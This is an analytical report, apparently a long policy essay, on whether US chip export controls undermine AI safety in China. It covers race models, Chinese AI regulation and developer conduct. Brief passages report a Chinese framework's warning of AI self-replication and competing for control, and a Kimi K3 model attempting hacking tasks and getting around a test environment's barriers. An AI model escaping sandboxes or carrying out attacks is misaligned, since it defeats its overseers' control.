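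Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) look more closely at the follower's decision in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A follower that waits may catch up and then deploy an equally powerful version at lower risk, but the leader may win first. The follower risks deploying early when enmity is high and its less advanced technology also has a decent chance of working. If either the enmity or that chance is low enough, the follower waits unless it catches up.

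Withholding chips makes the follower's technology less likely to succeed, which favors giving up, but it may also raise enmity, which favors gambling on safety. The most dangerous position is to be too close to the leader to give up but too far behind to win without cutting safety. China may be in this position, since its models trail the American frontier by months rather than years. If Beijing's enmity is also high, controls strict enough to hinder Chinese developers but too leaky to stop them could be worse for safety than either no controls or complete ones.

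*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that people cut safety when they fall behind, though it shows this less clearly than its title suggests. The study put 338 participants into two-player races. A safe move advanced a player 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but added to the risk of a setback after winning or tying. That risk could reach a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players were not more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, as the researchers had predicted they would be, and their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

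The result about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, being further ahead made an unsafe move less likely, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates point slightly the other way. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor, and players tended to take risks after their opponent did. Nobody in the game held anyone else back, and each player's setback hurt only that player. The experiment therefore provides modest evidence about racing but doesn't test the effect of denial.

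### The case for buying time

Supporters of chip controls can accept that followers sometimes take risks with safety and still argue that denial is good for safety overall. If the follower needs longer to catch up, the leader can slow down or pause without losing the race, use the time for safety research, and build the most dangerous systems only once it knows how to control them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners.

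*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern in a model of two firms. The firm behind always races. The firm ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader's pause doesn't require the follower to be receptive to restraint, and slowing the follower lengthens that pause.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much time denial might provide. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because it has fewer ideas left to absorb as the gap closes. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both sides race at full speed and 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research.

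| Change to the follower | Months to catch a leader that stops | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk if the leader pauses as long as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Absorbs the leader's ideas half as fast | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

The middle two rows represent hardware restrictions. These give the leader less than two months of extra time, and most of their benefit comes only if the leader uses that time to pause longer. The leader's pause cuts the risk by about 51 points, and the hardware limits cut it by about 5 more. Better protection of algorithms does more than either hardware measure, at least for changes of these sizes. Gan chose his inputs to illustrate a scenario and based some of them on another group's guesses, so the comparison between rows is more useful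 than the percentages.

Denial could also make a negotiated pause easier to enforce. Each side needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. In Gan's main case, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. However, denial also makes the deal less attractive to the follower, because a follower that expects a smaller share of control if the deal collapses into a race has less to gain from the deal and more reason to cheat. In one variant, this shortens the period in which cooperation is possible from almost 19 months to about 11.

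### Three replies

The country in the lead may not use its extra time for safety. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office in 2025, and that his administration then published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". The chip controls were already in force, so a protected lead did not prevent the leading state from dropping a safety rule. The change of president explains this better than the chip controls do, and companies can do safety research without a reporting requirement. But the argument that chip controls buy time for safety depends on the leader slowing down, which the US government was not trying to do.

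The follower can also adapt. Gan holds the growth of compute fixed, but Chinese companies have already found several ways to ease the chip shortage. Months gained early may therefore be lost later, when more capable systems make each month more valuable. A lead can also grow if better AI brings in money for more chips, a feedback that RAND, an American research organization, has modeled. How long the controls help depends on whether the follower adapts faster than this feedback widens the lead.

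The third reply is that denial increases hostility. Kot says Washington did much to escalate the AI competition when it went from restricting particular military users to restricting China as a whole. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on cooperation and deterrence, argues that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate an American national project to win control of advanced AI as high-risk for both war and loss of human control. These ratings are judgments, and the researchers' employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt.

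The evidence described so far is not enough to determine whether the rise in enmity outweighs the longer lead. The survey experiments measured public attitudes, but the outcome in the models depends on how bad an American victory would look to the people who direct China's AI program, compared with a disaster that hurt everyone.

Gan's main results also assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from both programs, for instance by using its AI for defense. If the follower's program continues instead, the leader's 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The risk falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 percent if it adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In that version, the follower's own care matters far more than a few months of delay. If denial made China even moderately less willing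 to do safety research or use American findings, the added risk could easily exceed the reduction from delay.

Stafford and Trager modeled nearly the opposite of denial in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leader shares some technical knowledge, and in return the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, it fails if the two sides are too close or too far apart in the race. Denial could therefore make such a deal workable or unworkable by changing the gap between rivals.

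### What scarce compute does to safety work

Chip shortages might also reduce safety work simply because it needs chips. Developers use compute to test whether a model gives dangerous answers, to train it to refuse, and to study how it works inside. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyze this with two equations:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

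Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the compute a developer uses for performance $p$ and safety $s$. Safety is the developer's odds of not causing a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive that compute is, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The key number, $\theta$, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

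If a developer loses half its compute and divides the rest in the same proportions, safety, $s$, is multiplied by $0.5^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, safety falls by 16 percent when $\theta$ is 0.5, because the developer does less safety work on a system that was already fairly easy to secure. When $\theta$ is 1.5, safety rises by 19 percent, because the weaker system is much easier to control. For two identical competitors that face the same compute price, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

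Export controls affect only one side, and the closest case in that paper is a subsidy that makes compute cheaper for one competitor. A modest subsidy often reduces overall safety, while a huge one makes disaster very unlikely, because the other competitor can no longer keep up and the favored one faces less pressure. When safety is easy to achieve, helping the stronger side widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut safety. This resembles the finding that a follower is most dangerous when it is behind but still has a chance. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because Robert Trager co-wrote both papers and both assume that safety and speed compete.

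Jensen and colleagues also weaken the argument that Washington should hold the advantage because American developers are more careful. In their model, subsidizing a competitor that takes safety much more seriously than its rival usually helps, at least if only the winner can cause a disaster. But subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse, because the rival responds by taking more risks. These results come from solving the model at many chosen values and have not been proven to hold in general.

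Theory does not settle the direction of the effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

Evidence from actual developers is indirect. Graham Webster argues that chip shortages encourage open-weight releases, but that is weak evidence about testing. Weak safeguards on a model like Kimi K3 could reflect a lack of chips, time or interest. Safety work may also use too little of a developer's compute for scarcity to matter much. Gan's scenario assumes that it uses 5 percent and that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. On those assumptions, halving safety's share slows safety learning by only about 15 percent. The figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a company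 short of chips could keep testing its models with little compute, and a decision to stop would mostly reflect its priorities.

Researchers could use the remote-access rule of November 2026 to check whether chip scarcity reduces safety work. The rule should hurt Chinese companies that rent chips abroad more than those that train on domestic hardware. If scarcity reduces safety work, the companies that rent should publish fewer test results or shorten testing before release, compared with both their own earlier practice and the companies that use domestic hardware. A company that releases models less often might test each one for longer, so researchers would need to measure testing effort per model as well as per year.

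*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes a policy that would avoid much of this problem. The United States would stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, monitored for dangerous uses. Developers would have compute for testing, and Washington could still cut off a dangerous project. The post concedes that Beijing might find the arrangement condescending. The remote-access rule moves policy away from such access.

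### Where real programs depart from the models

The leader's safety depends on its distance from whoever is in second place, and several American companies compete at the frontier. If the leading American company's closest rival is also American, slowing China does not change the company's lead $d$. The company may worry less about losing to a domestic competitor than to China, which would let it be more cautious. But chip controls alone cannot stop American companies from racing one another.

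The simplest models also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Chinese open-weight models are already used worldwide, so a careless release can do damage whether or not China is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises when the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own care, and the state that is behind is usually less careful.

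Safety measures do not always slow development. A chatbot that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and Jensen and colleagues note that buyers of self-driving cars want both performance and safety. A lagging company has no competitive reason to drop these precautions. But few customers would notice if it skipped tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons. Falling behind should therefore threaten frontier-risk rules more than ordinary product quality, and the backfire claim also predicts the most damage to those rules.

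Most of the models also treat each state as a single player in a race that ends when somebody wins. But in China, a startup decides how long to test a model, regulators decide what it must test for, and Party leaders decide how much both should care about the United States. The startup may be racing other Chinese companies for customers. AI also has no agreed finish line, so a state can fall behind, catch up and change its rules several times. Some observers argue that Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most powerful model first. If so, they may not be making the calculation that leads a desperate follower to gamble.

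## What happened to AI regulation inside China

The third premise of the backfire claim is that a state weakens its domestic safety regulation once it treats AI as a matter of national security. China kept issuing AI rules after the chip controls of October 2022, so the simplest version of that premise is wrong. A narrower version might still be right. Nearly all the Chinese rules that bind developers concern political content or everyday harms, while the texts about catastrophic risk are voluntary. This is roughly what one would expect if a race had displaced the more burdensome restraints, but Chinese regulation already followed this pattern before the controls.

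### Four periods of Chinese AI policy

Singer and Sheehan attribute looser Chinese rules to a feeling of being behind and stricter ones to confidence. They also consider the economy important, since strong growth makes strict rules easier to bear. The table shows American technology denial during each of the four periods into which they divide Chinese policy since 2017.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | American denial | AI rules |
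|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% | ZTE, then Huawei | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Huawei loses TSMC | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Chip controls on the whole country | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Tighter, with some easing in 2026 | Early signs of tightening |

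In the first period the science ministry ran AI policy, and the CAC, the internet regulator, had little say. That changed in 2020. Regulators stopped the share listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The CAC's rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules for deepfakes in January 2023. Some provisions were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". But through the rules the CAC gained a compulsory register of algorithms, which it later adapted for chatbots, and staff who knew how to deal with AI companies.

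American denial grew through the first three periods, while Chinese rules went from light to strict and then became looser. Denial alone can't explain that pattern, and the strict years are the hardest to reconcile with the backfire claim. They followed the measures against ZTE and Huawei. In October 2019 BIS also put SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. Singer and Sheehan name the same companies as leaders in facial recognition and video surveillance, the fields whose success persuaded many in the Party that China had caught up in AI. Within months of the listings, Beijing began regulating the technology sector more strictly.

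The blacklisting was hostile, but it did not make Chinese leaders feel behind, because the companies continued to dominate their markets. Rules did not loosen in 2020, which suggests that hostility alone is not enough to loosen them. The Party was also promoting self-reliance at the time through a strategy called "dual circulation", so a drive to replace foreign technology can evidently coexist with a crackdown on the companies expected to supply the replacements.

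Singer and Sheehan's theory also has weaknesses. It rests on only four periods, and confidence and growth rose and fell together in the first three, so nobody can say which mattered more. The theory is also about control in general. The same government that wrote the algorithm rules destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had nothing to do with AI. A return to control may therefore bring more censorship or more state influence over companies without more testing of dangerous models.

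### One rule, from April to July 2023

The generative AI regulation of 2023 is the best-documented case of a Chinese AI rule becoming weaker. In April, the CAC published a draft requiring developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs. A language model produces text by predicting likely words, so no developer can guarantee that the text is true, and the draft would have effectively banned these models if applied literally.

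Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Technology companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had particular reason to lobby because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users only a month earlier. Singer and Sheehan call this pushback unprecedented.

The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July and took effect on August 15. Developers now had to take effective measures to make their training data more accurate, instead of having to guarantee its accuracy, which was impossible. The Measures also exempted research and systems that a company does not offer to the public in China. They commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", a phrase that Webster traces to a formula Xi used in 2014. The Measures kept the requirements for testing and registration before public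 release, and Singer and Sheehan still describe the technical requirements that followed as highly burdensome. Many companies were nevertheless able to meet them, registering 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

The balance of power between agencies shifted as well. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, was the second of seven agencies to sign the Measures, after the CAC. Signature order is a recognized sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The NDRC also gained a wider role in checking whether new regulations, in AI and elsewhere, would hurt the economy or business confidence.

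Beijing put off a general AI law in the same period, after the strict years had encouraged talk of one. Legislative plans in 2025 suggested it was in no hurry, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide for companies, still describes a patchwork of laws, regulations and standards. Three groups of legal scholars have written their own model laws. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, so the delay may not be permanent.

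The softening supports the third premise in one respect, because a security argument served as a reason for a weaker rule. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled her analysis of the change with the Party slogan that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. But the softened provisions covered the content and data of public chatbots. The April draft had no tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of human control, so the race could not have led regulators to drop them.

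It is also fairly normal for a final rule to be softer than its draft. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that China's final rule on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, relaxed several of the draft's requirements. It became stricter about children, requiring parental consent for under-14s and banning virtual partners for minors. Chinese leaders had far more confidence in their developers by then than in 2023, so some of what looks like a retreat in July 2023 was probably just the result of consultation.

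### Three shocks in one autumn

The chip controls, ChatGPT and the economic slump all hit China in late 2022. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's DigiChina and HAI, calls the first two "dual shocks". No statistical method can separate three causes that arrived within a few weeks in one country, but each should have left somewhat different traces.

Rules well beyond AI also loosened, as one would expect in a slump. The NDRC's economic checks applied to regulation in general. In January 2023 regulators let the ride-hailing company Didi sign up new users again, ending a ban unrelated to AI chips. Economic news kept getting worse while the CAC revised its draft. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, the month before the softer text appeared, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a while.

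ChatGPT is the reason China needed a rule for generative AI, and the reason companies with chatbots to launch cared so much about that rule. DigiChina and Stanford HAI describe Chinese commentators asking why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, five years after the government's national AI plan. Chip controls could not have been the cause, because they were only a month old. Zeng describes ChatGPT as a threat both to China's standing and to the Party's control of ideas, which would also explain why Beijing first wrote a very strict draft and then relaxed it.

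The evidence that the chip controls affected regulation is weaker. Six months after they began, the CAC proposed the strictest AI rule it had ever written. This doesn't rule out an effect, since ChatGPT and the slump also came before the draft, and the CAC may simply have followed its habits until others objected. But the text changed between April and July 2023, when Washington announced no comparable new controls. The lobbying and the state of the economy did change in those months.

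The controls probably still mattered. Singer and Sheehan list them among the pressures that made Beijing willing to give up some control, and ChatGPT's lead would have alarmed Beijing less if the government could have bought any chip it wanted. It is fair to rank the slump and ChatGPT first and second, in either order, and the controls third.

Later rounds of denial allow a rough check on whether it leads Beijing to loosen its AI rules, because they didn't coincide with another release like ChatGPT. The United States tightened chip controls in October 2023 and December 2024 and blocked Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Over this period, China kept adding rules and guidance. The CAC's standards committee, known as TC260, finished detailed security requirements for generative AI in February 2024, the government adopted labeling rules in March 2025, and TC260 expanded its voluntary safety framework that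 September. China's direction didn't visibly change after the United States eased controls in January 2026 either. This check could easily miss a slow effect, since rules take a year or more to write, and it can't show how strict China's rules would have been without denial.

### The rules that grew under denial

The table sorts the main Chinese measures since 2023 by the kind of restraint they involve and how far they bind anyone.

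| Date | Measure | Kind of restraint | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Testing and registration of public generative AI services | Mostly political content, some product rules | Binding |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework, three editions | Frontier risk and product rules | Voluntary |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Frontier risk, contact with foreign institutes | No power over developers |
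| March 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Product rule, also useful for content control | Binding since September 2025 |
| October 2025 | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | General oversight | Binds the state in broad terms, adds no duties for developers |
| 2026 | AI companion rule | Product rule | Binding |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Product rule, with some loss-of-control measures | Official guidance |
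| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech on AI | Frontier risk, among other things | Political direction |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls on AI technology | Limits on release abroad | Binding once final |
| November 2026 | Frontier-safety report of a World Internet Conference committee | Frontier risk | None |

Official thinking about AI catastrophes developed over successive editions of the safety framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* records that TC260 published the first edition on September 9, 2024. In it, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this might begin with a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The article also reports that an expert commentary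 on the CAC's website described the danger as a threat to human survival.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in that edition, including ways to roll a model back to an earlier version. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the drafters of the third edition, from September 2026, warn of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. Official language about frontier risk thus became more specific over two years in which American controls mostly tightened.

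The framework still relies on developers to comply voluntarily. Its second edition recommends a national system of safety assessment, but a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary points out that the science of measuring AI risks is immature in China, as it is everywhere. Good measurement matters more where the state wants to avoid heavy-handed regulation, because safety then depends mostly on voluntary testing. TC260's practice guides are also practical guidance rather than binding regulation, according to Morrison Foerster.

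Rules for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, come closest to turning concern about loss of control into instructions. Under the joint guidelines of May 2026, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Concordia AI, a standards body has also published a 90-page report that maps eleven threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.

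The companion rule is much stricter. A University of Cologne blog on AI regulation describes rules of this kind, under which a provider must remind users after two hours of continuous use and must not obstruct anyone who wants to leave. The provider also needs a security assessment at launch, when it makes major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users. Chinese regulators therefore know how to set triggers for compulsory assessments. They could use a level of dangerous capability as the trigger instead, but have not done so.

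China's institutions for frontier AI safety are mostly networks of experts. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan think its claim to strong government support is credible. Foreign scientists had asked in 2024 for a Chinese safety institute, but a network that cannot demand access to a company's models is weaker than a government testing body.

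Before 2023, Chinese officials used "AI safety" mostly to mean control of content. Xi gave frontier safety its most prominent endorsement so far at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for better measures against loss of control. He also encouraged open source. Webster relays Matt Sheehan's warning that Xi uses "control" to cover more than preventing an AI system from going rogue, though it certainly includes that. A speech from Xi cannot stop a model release, but officials can cite it when they want a rule.

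A CAC-affiliated committee of the World Internet Conference published a report on frontier safety in November 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, notes that the report uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments, and takes this as a sign that China is ready to address cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of control. The report may have been timed for diplomatic effect, since it appeared days before Xi was due to meet President Trump. However, the World Internet Conference (2026) says that more than 50 experts were already discussing its outline on March 20, before the two governments had agreed on an official AI dialogue. Because the committee is international, the report is better evidence of what the CAC is willing to be associated with than of what it plans to require.

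Most of the binding measures in the table cover content and products, while most of the frontier measures are voluntary. The backfire claim predicts this split, but the split began before the chip controls. China's 2019 AI governance principles and 2021 AI ethics code were not mandatory, as Morrison Foerster notes, while the algorithm rules of March 2022 were. A government can also hesitate to bind its best developers without being the target of denial. The United States faces no chip denial, yet it has left frontier risk largely to voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked American companies to submit models for 30 days of government testing, and according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), Anthropic released a model later that month without submitting it.

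### Why Beijing lets companies publish their best models

The strongest case that denial reduced restraint is China's support for open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so a state that worried above all about misuse would be reluctant to let companies release them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that Beijing supports open release as a deliberate answer to the shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States. With open release, developers worldwide improve the models at no cost to China, domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to them, and government or military users can run them offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off.

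Open release also has causes unrelated to denial. Official support for open source goes back at least to the 2017 AI plan, and the 2021 five-year plan made it a priority, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Zhipu kept its main model closed in 2024, well after the chip controls began, and changed course only after DeepSeek had shown that an open model could make a company famous. A Zhipu director gave lack of trust as another reason, saying that American customers would not accept a paid service from a Chinese company.

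Differences between companies fit the shortage explanation somewhat better. ByteDance, which has plenty of servers and users, keeps its main models closed, while startups that can't serve everyone themselves publish their weights. But Alibaba, a huge cloud provider, kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed and then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. The chip shortage is probably one of several causes of open release, and it would matter most for the startups.

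Being behind may also make officials more relaxed about what these models can do. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, the Americans would probably run into it first, which would give Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models.

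If officials reason this way, denial weakens restraint by keeping China in second place, even without anger or talk of a race. Denial would also keep the models China releases less dangerous than American ones, so its net effect on safety is unclear. The plan fails if a danger first appears in a model whose weights are already public.

The same reasoning implies that Beijing should become stricter as its companies catch up, and it has begun to discuss doing so. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be near because Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was closing the gap with the frontier. At a roundtable that a Chinese court held in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Companies would only have to register basic models, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls,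 and companies would generally not publish the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to ordinary viewers through a commentary account, but none of these proposals is law.

### What the developers do

Chinese companies' formal safety commitments resemble those of companies elsewhere, and so does their record of keeping them. Around the time of DeepSeek's R1, sixteen companies announced domestic safety commitments modeled closely on those that companies from several countries had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, that compliance was patchy worldwide, and that DeepSeek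 was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, did publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most troubling case. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks for British and American government testers. NIST says the model could also attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack. The first version of the assessment came out on July 23, 2026, and Moonshot published the full weights four days later. The Straits Times reports that in August the model also got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

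The assessment shows that the safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show that they were weaker than American ones, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. In an open-weight model, refusals matter less than what the developer leaves out of the model to begin with, because a determined user can usually train refusals away.

Three months later, on October 24, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material and the reinforcement learning tasks while preserving the model's ordinary programming ability. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wants to avoid publishing weights that push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" outward. Moonshot limited a dangerous capability while it was short of chips and in the middle of a race, and it probably lost some customers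 who wanted the model for defensive work.

However, the pledge is easier for a follower to keep than for a leader. A company whose models trail the best American ones at hacking will rarely extend the absolute frontier, and the limit rises whenever those American models improve. Moonshot went further than the pledge required by removing the data. It almost certainly decided to do so well before the commerce ministry published its draft export controls on October 16, because changing the training data and retraining takes longer than eight days. The decision may instead reflect the reaction to Kimi K3 or the government's talks with AI companies over the summer.

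Other developers have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance among the events of autumn 2026. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November, a DeepSeek engineer, Gao Xi, said his colleagues were limiting some abilities of open models for safety reasons. The head of Alibaba's Qwen team, Liu Dayiheng, agreed that open models carry extra risks, because a developer cannot recall them and has no outer layer of protection around them. 光明网, the website of the state newspaper Guangming Daily, reported both remarks in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026). At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang promised that China would "continue to pursue open innovation", according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

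It is unclear whether these steps make the models safer. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported, based on its monitoring platform for frontier models, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. Scores can rise even when developers become more careful, because a more capable model is riskier at the same level of care.

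Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that the chip shortage was not steadily eroding safety work. Moonshot released K3 carelessly but took more care with K3.1 Pro, even though chips were still scarce. Outside tests and fear of AI-assisted hacking are more plausible reasons for the change. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) observes more broadly that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

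### Security as a reason for rules

By September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was arguing for stronger AI oversight. He published an essay in the CAC's journal that listed six major risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he put political security first and complained that "hostile forces" were using AI to spread rumors. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) points out that Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow AI development at about the same time.

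This is nearly a textbook case of securitization. A senior official declared a threat to the regime, which led to a demand for more control of AI but not for slower development. The essay is evidence against the view that the security frame simply displaces regulation, and also against the hope that security officials will become advocates of a pause. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI had noted an academic version of the argument, a Tongji University scholar's proposal to treat existential risks from AI as a national security issue.

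Anthropic's Mythos affected China partly because China had no access to it. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a government that praises open AI in public but privately fears one closed American model. FDD reports that Chinese cybersecurity companies with ties to the state responded by urging domestic developers to build "Mythos-class" systems. Being shut out of a dangerous model therefore made some people in China more worried about such models and also more eager to own one.

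Many of the new controls limit who may have Chinese technology, not the technology itself. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, provincial officials began screening its potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly had to hand over their passports. In June 2026 Beijing tightened its rules on outbound investment. The commerce ministry then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss export controls on AI models, which would involve simple licenses for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense.

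China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict the export of tools that find software vulnerabilities. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 technologies but exempts anything already public through open-source releases. Concordia AI writes that this is "not the end of open weight". The ban on exporting malware generators is a kind of safety limit, since the ministry cited attacks on infrastructure. But export controls don't restrict use inside China, so most of the draft is technology denial by China, for some of the same reasons that Washington gives for its own.

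The evidence suggests that treating AI as a security issue mostly redirected Chinese AI regulation and partly encouraged it. Regulators focused on hacking, keeping talent and technology in the country, and the political content that the Party had always cared about. There is little evidence that security concerns displaced regulation, apart from the softening of 2023 and the delayed AI law, and economic weakness explains both at least as well. The strongest remaining argument for displacement is that China has no binding rule on frontier risks four years into the chip controls, even though it has the staff, the legal checkpoints and, lately, the encouragement of its top leader. Technology denial may have contributed to that gap, mainly by leaving China short of chips and by making frontier risks seem less urgent to a country in second place. But the United States has a similar gap, which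 suggests that China's would probably exist without denial.

Beijing's response to Chen Bing's proposal would provide a clearer test than any speech or framework. Requiring a security assessment before a company publishes a frontier model would restrict Chinese users as well as foreign ones and slow Chinese developers down. If Beijing adopted this requirement while American chip controls remained in force, the third premise would fail for the rules it concerns most. If Beijing adopted only the export controls, Chinese models would be harder for foreigners to get but no safer for people in China.

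## What happened to China's AI safety talks with the United States

The fourth premise of the backfire claim is that a state denied technology stops engaging with others on AI safety. If so, new American controls should lead Beijing to cancel talks about AI risk, postpone them or let them lapse, but mostly they have not. China has repeatedly taken part in such talks within weeks of a new control, and in November 2026 it kept to its plans when Washington moved against rented chips three days before a summit. But the talks have produced very little, so China's continued participation is weaker evidence of receptiveness than it looks.

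### Controls and talks on one timeline

| American measure | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: chip controls on the whole country | February 2023: China endorses a call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague | 4 months |
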